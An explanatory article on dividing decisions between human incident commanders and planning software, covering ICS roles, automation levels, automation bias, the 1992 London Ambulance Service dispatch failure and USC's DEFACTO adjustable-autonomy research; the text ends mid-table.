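# How human commanders and planning software divide decisions in emergency response

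## Who decides in an emergency, and what software can take over

Emergency response is the work that fire, ambulance, police and rescue services do in the first hours and days after an accident or disaster. Much of it consists of deciding which crews and vehicles go where, and in what order, under a plan that someone has to revise when the facts change. Software has made some of these assignments since at least 1992, when the London Ambulance Service let a computer assign its crews. A planning agent is a program of this kind, which proposes or issues assignments, schedules or plans based on a model of the situation.

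An emergency response involves several different decisions, which responders divided among themselves before they had any software. Software may make some of these decisions and not others, so a reader learns very little from being told that a system is "automatic" or that a human remains in charge of it.

### Commanders, sections and dispatchers

American responders organise under the Incident Command System (ICS), which puts one person, the incident commander, in overall charge of an incident. According to instructor notes from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the commander develops the objectives and approves the written plan and every request to order or release resources. FEMA's *Lesson 4*, a course summary, lists four sections beneath the commander. Operations directs the tactical work. Planning tracks the situation and every crew and machine, drafts the plan, and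 looks for problems that could arise after the current operational period. Logistics provides the communications, food, supplies and medical support that responders need, and Finance and Administration handles costs and claims. On a small incident, the commander does all of this work without setting up any sections.

Span of control, the number of people who report directly to one supervisor, limits how much a commander can run in person. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristic* gives one supervisor to five subordinates as the best ratio, though only as a guideline, and FEMA's *NIMS Management* gives a range of three to seven. (NIMS is the National Incident Management System, the framework to which ICS belongs.) When more people are needed, the commander appoints supervisors in between, so on a large incident the commander doesn't pick the crew for each task, even without planning software.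 According to FEMA's *Lesson 3 Overview*, the commander sets the goals and the general approach, and Operations decides the tactics. For example, if the objective is to stop a chemical spill from spreading into a river by 6 p.m. and the commander decides to use barriers, Operations chooses the damming material and where to put it.

All this goes into the incident action plan, which covers one operational period, the time set for carrying out its tactics. The plan states what must be done, who is responsible, how people will communicate and what to do if someone gets hurt. Producing it takes a cycle of meetings on objectives, strategy and tactics, then a planning meeting, an approval and a briefing. There is no time for this in the first minutes. The first responder to arrive takes command, sizes up the scene and sets immediate objectives, and a briefing form sometimes serves as the plan until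 a Planning Section exists.

A fire chief at a house fire probably already has the authority to command as part of the job. When an incident lies outside the commander's jurisdiction or exceeds the commander's existing powers, or when the law requires it, an agency head or elected official delegates the authority, ideally in writing. FEMA recommends that the document cover legal and financial limits, reporting requirements, the agency's priorities and the conditions that must be met before command passes to someone else. The wildland-fire template from the National Interagency Fire Center (NIFC) grants "full authority for the management of the resources" and the spending of funds, and ends with a line for the commander to sign: "I accept this delegation."

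A completed example in NIFC's *Sample Delegations of Authority Agency Administrator to IMT and Leader's Intent* (2023) gives the commander of the Crystal River Fire in Colorado a numbered list of considerations, with firefighter and public safety first and low environmental damage second. Some of the commander's priorities are therefore set by more senior officials. The Nevada Division of Emergency Management tells such officials that they keep control of an incident by setting policy and giving guidelines on priorities, objectives and constraints. Under FEMA's rules, the official who grants the authority still has ultimate responsibility for the outcome.

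Unlike a commander, a dispatcher in a control room handles many emergency calls at a time, assigning vehicles and crews from one shared pool. The commander at a collapsed building wants more crews, but the dispatcher also has to consider calls that haven't come in yet, such as a heart attack across town. ICS has a similar role called area command, which can oversee several incidents that each have their own command, according to CCAHA (2020), a US conservation centre for art and historic artifacts. Agencies set up an area command only if they need one, whereas dispatchers share crews among incidents all day.

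### One collapse, six decisions

Suppose part of an apartment block collapses and eight rescue crews arrive. Eight is more than one supervisor should handle, so the commander splits the site into a west division and a north division with four crews each. During the first shift somebody has to do the following:

1. Set the objectives. For instance, search every reachable void on the north side by 6 p.m., and shore up the west wall.
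2. Rank them, since eight crews can't do everything at once.
3. Allocate the crews: which of the eight go north, and which have the cutting gear that the west wall needs.
4. Schedule them: who starts when, who relieves whom, what has to wait until the shoring is in.
5. Release the order, so that a proposal on a screen or whiteboard becomes an instruction that a crew acts on.
6. Stop or change the order when a wall shifts, or when a crew hears tapping somewhere else.

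Strategy here means setting objectives, ranking them, and setting any limits on how crews may work. FEMA uses the word more narrowly, for the general approach to an objective already set. Replanning means computing new assignments because the situation, the resources or people's answers have changed.

Release, the step of ordering an allocated crew to go, is easy to overlook. With a whiteboard, allocation and release are nearly the same act, because the chief who moves the crew's magnet also radios the order. Software can separate the two steps, since a program can compute an allocation and then either wait or send it straight to the crew's terminal.

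More people can also stop an action than can plan one. Under ICS, the commander approves the plan, but a safety officer has emergency authority to stop unsafe acts during operations.

### What a planner computes

A planning program works with a state, actions, constraints and a score. The state describes the current situation, including where each crew is, what it can do and which rooms nobody has searched. The actions are the available moves, such as sending crew 3 to the north stairwell. The constraints rule out some moves. For example, they might prevent crews from working more than two hours without relief, or prevent anyone from entering the west side before the shoring holds. The score is a number the program calculates for each candidate plan to compare it with the others. The program searches for the combination of actions that satisfies the constraints and has the highest score,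 or the best score it can find in the time available.

If each of the eight crews could go to any of five work areas, there would be 5⁸, or 390,625, possible allocations, ignoring the order in which the crews work. A chief at a whiteboard considers a handful of these and has to start again when a crew drops out. A computer can score them all, then score every allocation of the remaining seven crews.

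The score is where values come in. Say that two crews are free and can go to one of two places (the figures are invented). On the north side three people are probably alive, each with a 50% chance of getting out, so the expected number of survivors is 1.5. On the west side there is one person, trapped and talking, with a 90% chance, which makes 0.9. A score that counts expected survivors sends the crews north. Now suppose that the north side lies under a leaning wall, and that working there carries an expected 0.1 rescuer deaths. The score might become:

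expected survivors − *w* × expected rescuer deaths

Here *w* is the weight on a rescuer's life. North scores 1.5 − 0.1*w* and west scores 0.9, so the crews go north if *w* is below 6 and west if it is above 6. The person who set *w* to 5 or 7, perhaps in an office a year earlier, decided whether crews would go under that wall.

Written priorities don't set an exchange rate between goals. FEMA ranks life safety first, stabilising the incident second and property third, but adds that these aren't sequential steps, because crews often pursue them at the same time. The Crystal River delegation puts firefighters and the public together on its first line. A human commander can work with such guidance and settle the hard trade-offs as they come up, but a program needs an exchange rate or an equivalent rule.

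Even a scoring rule that looks neutral reflects a choice about what matters. *Design of a GIS-based Assistant Software Agent for the Incident Commander* (Nourjou, Hatayama and colleagues, 2014) describes GICoordinator, a map-based assistant for the commander of an urban search-and-rescue team. Its scheduler minimises the total time the tasks take. If a crew has two sites, one needing an hour's work and the other three hours, it finishes after four hours whichever site it takes first, ignoring travel. A score based on total time therefore rates the two orders as equal, though the order may matter greatly to the people under the rubble.

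GICoordinator also shows how much of the list a designer might give to software. The human specifies and revises high-level strategies. The software assigns field units to those strategies and draws up a schedule of who does what work, where, when they start and finish, and how many tasks each unit should complete. When several assignments would carry out the strategy, the commander can choose among them or tell the system to search for the best one. During the work, the software revises the schedule and can take units off one sub-goal without asking. People therefore still set and rank the objectives, while the software does most of the allocating and scheduling and makes some of the changes.

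Nourjou and colleagues also wanted the software to recommend corrections to the commander's strategy in real time, because a commander may choose a bad strategy with catastrophic results. They left that function to a later paper. They describe an architecture but report no trial in which commanders used it, so their work is evidence of how designers think decisions can be divided, and much weaker evidence that the division works.

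### Approving, vetoing and finding out afterwards

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, supplied much of the vocabulary for describing how people and machines divide work. They distinguished four types of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. A search drone might gather images and flag possible victims by itself while a person still chooses whom to rescue first.

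The degrees of automation for choosing and acting form a ten-point scale that comes from earlier work by Sheridan. The wording below follows *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard.

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Acts without human intervention |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
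| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 5 | Acts once the person approves |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 1 | Offers no assistance |

For a commander or dispatcher, the biggest differences in the table are between levels 5, 6 and 7. At level 5, an order needs approval, so the crews wait if the commander is busy on the radio. At level 6, the order goes out unless the commander objects, even if the commander was too busy to respond. At level 7, the order goes out before the commander hears of it, and the only remedy is to call the crew back.

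The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" summarize the scale. A person is in the loop if the software's proposals take effect only after that person approves them, and on the loop if the software's decisions take effect unless the person steps in. The US military uses the terms similarly. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sorts them by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not by how sophisticated the technology is. An operator on the loop can monitor a weapon and halt it. "Out of the loop" means that the weapon needs no further human intervention once activated.

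A human "in the loop" can have either of two different jobs. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses the term to mean that no action happens without a human's approval. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), a study of drones for emergency search, the traditional human in the loop is the primary decision-maker, who makes the plans and approves the actions that the system carries out. The difference matters because a commander who only approved a plan may not know why it puts a crew on the north side, as the person who drew it up would.

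Time is the usual reason for switching between human approval and human supervision. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* recommends approval for separate decisions with long gaps between them, and supervision where human decision-making may be too slow. A single system can combine the two. In the rescue scenarios of *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020), a person must confirm that a drone on a low autonomy setting has spotted a victim before the drone starts tracking. But the drone itself decides whether to deliver a flotation device, based on whether the device or the rescue boat would arrive sooner.

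The FAA standard is more cautious. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, it advises designers to let software do no more than suggest a preferred option, which is level 4. Applied to a building collapse, this would bar software from releasing any order. The advice comes from aviation, and it doesn't address what to do when waiting for a person is dangerous.

### What a person loses by not planning

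Planning by hand is slow, and a person can consider only a few of the possible allocations, which is a good reason to give allocation and scheduling to software. But the person who remains responsible has to recognise a bad plan and know what to do instead, and people learn much of this by planning.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in industrial plants, where designers typically automated normal running and left the operator to take over when something went wrong. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it, and they recall that knowledge well only if they use it often. They also need to keep track of the plant's current state, which takes time to learn, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to see what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching an automatic system is less skilled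 and knows less about its current state, yet has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happened. She also calls monitoring "an impossible task" when the computer is used because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster. No person can then check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable in some general way.

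Some of this does not carry over to a collapsed building, where the commander is hardly bored and follows events by radio and by looking at the site. The commander lacks narrower knowledge, namely which alternatives the program rejected and which assumption about the west wall the whole schedule depends on. Overriding the program requires this knowledge, because pulling one crew out of a tight schedule may leave three others waiting for it.

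People also make mistakes with the right information in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking it enough. The psychologist Linda Skitka, who studied it for NASA, describes two kinds of error in *Automation*. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the aid did not detect it, and a commission error when they follow the aid without verifying it or against contrary evidence. Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44, against 0.18 for those without it. On six other events the aid's recommendation contradicted the other instruments. The students followed it 3.92 times on average, although they had been told that the instruments were always accurate and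 the aid was not.

The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, so a service that looked at average performance would reasonably buy the aid. But the aided students made their extra errors when the aid was wrong, and the human is there to catch its mistakes.

These participants were students at a desk, and experiments on checking plans under time pressure come closer to a control room. Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem, however. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found complacency in both experts and novices when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention, as tasks normally do in a command post. Simple practice did not overcome this complacency.

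Bainbridge's remedies all have drawbacks. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. The computer could also make decisions using methods and a pace that a person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. For planning software with 390,625 allocations to compare, this could mean giving up part of the search it was built to do. Having the person make every decision alongside the machine is not enough either. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which operators performed worse with computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

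## London, 1992: an ambulance service lets a computer assign its crews

On 26 October 1992 the London Ambulance Service began using a computer to choose the ambulance for most emergency calls. Staff had taken over again by the next afternoon. The regional health authority that managed the service asked three outsiders to investigate: the head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former conciliator of labour disputes. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) shows which decisions the computer took over and why people couldn't correct them in time.

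The service covered 6.8 million residents with 305 emergency ambulances. It received 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day, of which 1,300 to 1,600 came through the 999 emergency number.

### Choosing an ambulance from paper forms

Under the old system, a control assistant who answered a 999 call wrote the details on a printed form, looked up the place in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. At the other end, a colleague picked it up, checked whether it duplicated another call, and passed it to the allocator for the north-east, the north-west or the south of the city. The allocator chose which ambulance to send, using crews' reports to the radio operator and the forms kept for each vehicle in an "activation box". Someone else then telephoned the ambulance station, or had the radio operator call the crew if it was already on the road. National standards allowed three minutes for the whole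 process.

Much of an allocator's skill was local knowledge. Wong and Blandford (2001), in *Naturalistic Decision Making in Emergency Ambulance Command and Control*, interviewed London dispatchers some years later, when people were choosing the ambulances again. One explained that for a call from the SE16 postal district, a dispatcher would look for an ambulance from Rotherhithe, then Deptford, then Waterloo, and if they were all out, send one from Bloomsbury or Oval. Before the computer arrived, a station or its crews could also decide which of their ambulances answered a call, a practice managers considered outdated.

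The paper system was slow, and London's response times fell far short of the national standards. Staff relied on memory to spot duplicate calls. When a caller rang back to ask where the ambulance was, the control assistant often had to get up and ask an allocator. Everyone who gave evidence to the inquiry team wanted a computer system of some kind.

### The eleven-minute rule

To choose an ambulance, the new system needed a record of where each one was and whether it was free. A tracking system reported positions, and crews reported their status by pressing buttons on a terminal in the cab as they moved through a job. The call taker typed in the address, a computer gazetteer located it, and the program proposed the nearest ambulance recorded as available. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could accept the proposal and send the order straight to the cab. The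 designers hoped to get an ambulance moving in under a minute in simple cases.

Allocators still assigned crews to calls that had no ambulance within 11 minutes, which the designers expected to be a minority. Other staff, called exception rectifiers, handled the messages that the system generated when a person had to resolve a problem in its records.

This is roughly level 5 on the ten-point scale of automation, because a person accepted each proposal. But that person was a call taker, skilled at getting an address from a frightened caller rather than at knowing which ambulance could reach it, so the approval was probably a weak check. The design didn't allow for a strong one because, as the inquiry team pointed out, the system would have worked worse if staff had regularly questioned the computer's choices. Staff had to trust it completely, which required it to be right all the time.

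The rule also left the hardest calls to the human allocators, and they got more of them when most ambulances were out, because fewer calls then had an ambulance within 11 minutes. The software was also slowest at these times, because calculating travel times took more processing when the available ambulances were further away.

### How the errors multiplied

For months before 26 October, the service had run the same software semi-manually. Printers produced paper copies of each call, and an allocator in each division worked alongside a radio operator, correcting vehicle records and overriding the computer's proposals where necessary. At 7 a.m. that day, the service took away the paper and the activation boxes. It had rearranged the control room and separated the allocators from the radio operators. It also began treating London as one area instead of three, and used only the ambulances the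 computer proposed.

Early on there were few calls, and staff could cope with the errors. The following example is invented, but each step in it comes from the inquiry team's account. An ambulance has just delivered a patient to a hospital near Waterloo. The crew presses the button to show that it is free, but the signal is lost in a radio blackspot. The computer still lists the ambulance as busy, so when someone collapses three streets away, it proposes a vehicle from several miles off. Because the finished job never went through the full sequence of statuses, the system also puts it back on the list of calls awaiting attention, and a second ambulance may be sent to it. The system also generates an exception message, which somebody has to deal with.

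Bad records had several causes besides lost signals. Crews sometimes forgot to press a button, pressed the buttons in the wrong order, or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. The radio channels clogged at shift changes, when everybody logged on at once. The tracking software also failed to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet until the suppliers corrected a formula that month.

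As the number of calls rose, exception messages came in faster than staff could handle them. Unhandled messages generated more messages, and the growing queue slowed the whole system. The screens didn't rank the messages by importance, and older ones scrolled off the top, where they were easy to miss. At one stage new call summaries appeared so quickly that allocators lost time trying to keep them on the screen. Someone eventually cleared the exception queue to speed up the system, which probably left more patients with no ambulance on the way.

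Patients who were still waiting rang again. There were too few call takers to handle these repeat calls, and the average time to answer a call peaked at about ten minutes on 26 October. Crews who arrived late met angry people, and the crews' frustration may have led more of them to press buttons out of order or take a different vehicle, adding errors to the records the program used to choose the next ambulance.

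A backlog normally shrinks when demand falls, but this one kept growing because the errors created more work, which used up the staff time, computing speed and ambulances that could have corrected them. The figures support this explanation. On both days the service carried fewer emergency patients than its October daily average, and the number of calls was only 6% above average after the inquiry team adjusted for the extra repeat calls. Managers had suggested that the two days were unusually busy, and Hansard (1992), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the Health Secretary, Virginia Bottomley, blamed "exceptional circumstances" on 28 October. Most of the extra calls seem to have come from people asking what had happened to their ambulance.

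### Why the allocators couldn't take over

The computer never crashed on those two days. It was unacceptably slow at times, but it worked as designed, and staff had no clear moment when they could declare it broken.

To overrule a bad choice, the allocators also had to know where a better ambulance was. Until that morning, they had learned this from the activation box and a radio operator at the same desk. Now the only full record of the fleet was in the computer, and that record contained the errors. Bainbridge's plant operators, by contrast, could at least watch the process for a while before they took it over.

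The radio might have filled the gap, but on 26 October the service had told staff to keep voice traffic to a minimum, because in previous weeks frustrated crews had jammed the channels and blocked orders sent as data. As a result, more of those orders got through, but some were wrong, and with so little voice traffic nobody corrected them.

Checking an ambulance made matters worse, because clicking on it changed its status and prevented anyone else from assigning it while the allocator tried to reach its crew. The inquiry team also heard that one allocator had been allocating ambulances without mobilising them, so the screen showed an ambulance for those calls although no crew had been ordered to go.

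### The crash of 4 November

On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to semi-manual working. Call takers still used the computer, but it printed each call on paper, and staff found an ambulance by contacting the nearest station. The service also put more call takers on each shift. This arrangement worked reasonably well for a week.

Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November the system slowed down and then froze because its server had run out of memory. About three weeks earlier, a programmer from Systems Options, the small firm that wrote the software, had accidentally left in a piece of code that used up a little memory every time the system mobilised a vehicle and never released it. The fault was unrelated to how the system chose ambulances. Restarting the workstations didn't help, and staff could no longer print calls or send orders through the computer.

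A second server should have taken over, but Systems Options had set up that fallback for the paperless version of the system, and the service was running the version with printers. The service had added the printers as a stopgap in January, when it missed its first deadline, and nobody had tested what would happen to them if the main server failed.

Staff listened to the voice recordings to make sure they hadn't lost any calls, then switched entirely to paper, telephone and radio. Disruption was slight, partly because it was the middle of the night. It probably also helped that the computer had obviously stopped and that staff already had paper in their hands. The service coped better with this shutdown than it had when the computer was running as designed on bad data.

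### The claims about deaths

The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss* described lost calls, several ambulances being sent to one incident, and others taking hours to arrive. Press reports linked as many as 20 deaths to the breakdown, and the National Union of Public Employees said the untested computer had "directly led to patients dying".

The inquiry team answered that only a coroner could decide whether a late ambulance had caused a death. Coroners' courts had considered 26 cases involving the service since November 1991 and had not blamed it for a death in any of them. The team asked every outlet that had run the stories to make this clear, but the request did little to stop the figure from being repeated. *Safety failure*, an account on the University of Cambridge computer laboratory's website, cites the inquiry but repeats that the collapse "is believed to have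 led to the loss of about 20 lives".

The figure of 20 deaths may have begun as a count of inquests, though this is a guess. On the eve of the report's publication, The Independent noted that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown, which could easily have been turned into 20 deaths caused by the computer. No official finding supports that figure or any other. But the coroners' findings don't prove that every patient would have died anyway, since a cause can contribute to a death without being proved in court.

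### Was automatic allocation the mistake?

A good deal of evidence suggests that the project was rushed and would have failed whatever job the computer had been given, though the failure can also be read as a case against letting a computer choose ambulances.

Consultants had told the service to allow 19 months even for a ready-made system, and longer for a new one. Managers told bidders that the deadline of 8 January 1992 was non-negotiable, and signed the contract in August 1991. The winning bid, at £937,463, was about £700,000 below the nearest rival and included only £35,000 for the dispatch software. Systems Options had built only administrative systems for emergency services. Nobody tested the whole system together before it went live. On 26 October it still had 81 known faults, including two in a category that the service defined as preventing the system from working in operation.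 According to Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993), Don Page, who led the inquiry, criticised the timescale, the lack of training and managers who hadn't listened to staff in a radio interview.

The Independent reported that, according to Labour's health spokesman, the junior health minister Tom Sackville had blamed staff five days before the failure, telling MPs that the problems were "behavioural rather than technical". The inquiry team found only circumstantial evidence that some crews had misused the equipment, and thought misuse was at most one of many causes.

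None of this justifies the decision to rely on automatic allocation. Even a better-run project with faultless software would have had bad data, and would have sent the wrong ambulance when its records were wrong. The inquiry team judged the tracking equipment about as reliable as any could be in a city, where buildings and radio noise will always corrupt some signals. It also believed that most of the wrong allocations came from incorrect ambulance positions and statuses, and fewer from faults in the allocation program.

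The best evidence comes from comparing the weeks before and after 26 October. The same software gave a tolerable, though uneven, service while people could override it, but collapsed within two days once they couldn't. The ambulance service also changed the control room, the staffing pattern and the geographical organisation of its work that morning, and added call takers afterwards, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from automatic allocation alone. Several of those changes, however, removed the people and paper that had been catching the computer's errors. Automatic allocation could probably have worked with much better data, and the service's worst mistake seems to have been removing the means of correction when it knew the data was poor.

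The inquiry team took a similar view. It found "very little wrong with the overall concepts" but called the decision to use only the computer's allocations a high-risk move.

### Automatic allocation comes last

The inquiry team recommended building a new system in stages over up to four years, with each stage beginning only once staff trusted the one before. In the first stage, the computer would take calls, find addresses and print the details for allocators. In the second, allocators would see reliable ambulance positions and statuses on a screen, but they would still choose ambulances by their own judgement. Crews would at first receive orders by voice on an open radio channel, so that a nearby crew about to become free could offer to take the job.

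The computer would send orders directly to vehicles only from the third stage, when its proposals would also be tried out as suggestions to the allocators. Call takers could accept those proposals and mobilise ambulances only once everyone had complete confidence in them, and only within limits, such as when the ambulance was less than 10 minutes away. That limit is close to the earlier eleven-minute rule. The team kept the original goal but moved it to the end because it thought the risk from bad allocations outweighed the time saved by letting call takers send ambulances.

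The service brought in a replacement for the 1992 system in 1996, according to McGrath's *The Golden Circle*. By the time Wong and Blandford studied the control room, it was handling 3,200 to 3,800 emergency calls a day, far more than in 1992. People were choosing the ambulances. The computer sent each call to one of seven desks, each responsible for a sector of the city. At each desk, a controller printed the call on a paper ticket, picked an ambulance and told a colleague to contact it. The ticket went into a metal box with a slot for each ambulance. If the back of the ticket faced the controller, the crew had finished and was heading home.

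Controllers said they always sent the nearest ambulance, but the examples they gave were more complicated. One controller described having two calls to cover at once and sending an ambulance slightly further than necessary so that the second patient wouldn't face a very long wait. A program that assigns the nearest vehicle to each new call would miss this option, but one that compares plans for both calls together could find it.

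They were also wary of letting the computer merge calls from the same place. They pointed out that during the response to a train crash at Waterloo station, a bus might knock someone down just outside, and automatic merging could hide that call among dozens about the crash. Wong and Blandford reported a suggestion that the computer should flag possible duplicates for a person to confirm.

A ticket put in the box the wrong way round made a busy ambulance look free, and controllers wasted time switching between screens to compare calls. The study consisted of 13 interviews about memorable incidents, so it explains how controllers reasoned but can't show whether they chose better than software would have.

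The computer later took over more of the communication. Digital Health's *London Ambulance computer crashes nine times*, a report from a fortnight of failures in the mid-2000s, describes a system that was supposed to alert the nearest ambulance automatically. The computer may have chosen that ambulance itself or only relayed a controller's order. During the crashes, staff wrote down calls by hand, looked at maps and directed crews by radio.

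The ambulance service had to use paper again in June 2011, when it tried and failed to switch to a system called CommandPoint. This time it put the old system back and ran three live tests before trying again. Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012) reported that the service made the final switch at 3 a.m. on 28 March 2012.

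## DEFACTO: software that decides when to ask the commander

London's eleven-minute rule for dividing decisions stayed the same however busy the allocators were. Under adjustable autonomy, by contrast, the right to make a decision moves between person and software during the work. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) built a system of this kind, DEFACTO, for large fires. Its software allocated fire engines and could hand some of those decisions to the incident commander.

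### A program for each fire engine

*The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) considers a missile attack on an airliner landing at Los Angeles, with fires breaking out in several places at once. In the simulation, a few buildings are already burning, and the fires spread to neighbouring buildings unless fire engines contain them quickly.

Each simulated engine has a proxy, a program that represents it in the team. The proxies divide the work by passing tokens. Each token represents a task, such as fighting the fire at one building, and includes the minimum capability an engine needs for it. A proxy that receives a token keeps the task if its engine meets that minimum and has the resources. Otherwise, it passes the token to another proxy. If an engine has more tasks than it can handle, its proxy keeps those that make the best use of the engine and passes on the rest.

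The commander sees a map and a list of tasks that the proxies have handed over, and can assign engines to those tasks. According to Schurr, Marecki and colleagues in *The Future of Disaster Response* (2005), the proxies make the overwhelming majority of coordination decisions and refer only key ones to people. For example, they would let the firefighter who would have to enter a burning building decide whether to accept the job of rescuing someone inside.

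Fire departments used DEFACTO for training. Teamcore (2007), the USC research group behind it, describes exercises at the Los Angeles Fire Department that required dozens of senior staff for hours until DEFACTO's simulated responders replaced the role-players. Campus Technology's *USC Computer Science Grad Thesis Helps Train Firefighters* (2007) reports similar training at the separate Los Angeles County department. Neither source describes DEFACTO directing engines at a real fire.

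### How long to wait for an answer

The method for deciding when to ask came from office software. In 2000, members of a USC research group each had a program called Friday, which rescheduled their meetings, volunteered them for presentations and ordered their lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that if Friday had learned to leave a decision to its user, it at first waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. One user's Friday then reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another user's Friday postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

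Scerri and colleagues concluded that the software should plan a sequence of moves in advance, which they called a transfer-of-control strategy. Some moves give the decision to a person or to the software, perhaps with a time limit. Others allow more time for the decision by changing the team's plans, such as moving the meeting back 15 minutes. In a simple sequence, the software asks the person, waits up to five minutes, then takes the decision back. In a longer one, it might ask, postpone the meeting, ask again and then decide.

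To compare sequences, the software needs estimates of how good each party's decision would be, how soon each would answer, what delay costs, and what buying time costs and gains. A decision is worth its expected quality minus the cost of having waited for it. If the software asks a person and takes the decision back at time *T*, the expected value is

∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*Q*ₚ − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + *S*(*T*) [*Q*ₛ − *W*(*T*)]

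Here *Q*ₚ and *Q*ₛ are the qualities of the person's and the software's decisions, *W*(*t*) is the total cost of waiting until *t*, *p*(*t*) is the probability density of an answer at *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the probability that no answer has come by *T*. The integral covers cases where the person answers by *T*, and the last term covers the rest.

Suppose a commander's choice of where to send an engine is worth 10 points and the software's is worth 6 (these figures are invented). The commander answers after 30 seconds on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of an answer in the next second is about one in 30, however long the software has already waited. Since an answer adds 4 points, each second of waiting gains about 4/30, or 0.133, points on average. The software should wait only while each second of delay loses fewer points than that.

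| Cost of delay per second | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting indefinitely | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 7 | Keep waiting |
| 0.2 | 6 | 4 | Act at once |
| 0.01*t*, where *t* is the seconds already waited | 6 | 1 | Take the decision back after 13.3 seconds (value 6.8) |

A time limit helps only in the last row. Scerri and colleagues proved more generally that if the harm from delay doesn't accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant, software that has given a person the decision should not take it back. A fire that spreads from building to building is more like the last row, because each minute of delay does more damage than the one before.

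With the 13.3-second limit, the commander answers only 36% of requests in time, so the software makes nearly two-thirds of the decisions itself even though it asks every time. For the commander, this is close to level 6 on the ten-point scale of automation, since the software's choice goes ahead if the commander doesn't answer in time.

A slower commander also gets less time. If the average answer took 60 seconds, waiting would gain only 0.067 points a second, and the software would take the decision back after 6.7 seconds. The commander would answer within that time in only about one case in ten. But a commander may be slow because the decision is difficult, and human judgement may then be worth much more than 10 points.

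The method worked well in the office. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the researchers replaced the early version with one based on this model, the worst mistakes didn't recur. Friday still made small mistakes, such as asking its user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

### Three volunteers and up to ten engines

An office program deals with one user and one decision at a time, whereas a commander faces a whole team of engines with several fires to fight. Schurr and colleagues wanted to know whether transfers of control would still help, and they compared four arrangements:

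- **Team only:** the proxies allocate every engine.
- **Person only:** every decision goes straight to the person.
- **Engine, then person:** each proxy acts individually and passes the person any task that its engine can't perform immediately.
- **Team, then person:** a task goes through all the proxies, and reaches the person only if none of them takes it.

Three volunteers tried the three arrangements that involved a person, with teams of 4, 6 and 10 engines. Each volunteer did 27 runs of 15 minutes, three for each combination, which took about nine hours including two hours of practice. The fires started in the same places every time, and the score was the number of buildings saved. DEFACTO had two maps, a densely built block in Kobe, Japan, and the more open USC campus. Schurr and colleagues don't say which map the volunteers used, or whether any volunteer had commanded at a real fire.

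With four engines, the proxies saved 50 buildings on their own, and the arrangements that included a person saved more. (Schurr and colleagues charted the other building counts without giving exact numbers.) With ten engines, the proxies on their own beat every arrangement that included volunteer 1 or volunteer 3. This contradicted an earlier study by some of the same researchers, which had concluded that human involvement always helped.

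The other surprise was that adding engines sometimes made results worse. When the proxies worked alone, every increase in team size saved more buildings. But when volunteers 2 and 3 shared the work with the proxies, they did worse with six engines than with four under both shared arrangements, though their results recovered with ten.

### Why people and extra engines sometimes hurt

A limit on attention could explain the results with ten engines. In Schurr and colleagues' model, a person makes better decisions than the proxies but starts later and can direct only so many engines effectively. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an engine achieves 1 unit of work when a proxy directs it and 1.5 when a person does, but that the person can manage only six engines. With four engines, the person's team achieves 6 units and the proxies' team 4. With ten, the person's team achieves 9 and the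 proxies' team 10, because the person still directs six engines as well as before but the other four do nothing useful.

The sharp drop at six engines doesn't fit this model, which predicts that a person's results level off but never fall as the team grows. To find the cause, Schurr and colleagues first estimated how many engines the volunteers used effectively. The number was about the same in a team of six as in a team of four, so a loss of capacity couldn't explain the drop. The researchers then counted the allocations each volunteer made.

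| Allocations with 4 / 6 / 10 engines | Person only | Engine, then person | Team, then person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 1 | 91 / 92 / 154 | 118 / 128 / 132 | 104 / 83 / 64 |
| Volunteer 2 | 138 / 129 / 180 | 146 / 144 / 72 | 109 / 120 / 38 |
| Volunteer 3 | 117 / 132 / 152 | 133 / 136 / 97 | 116 / 58 / 57 |

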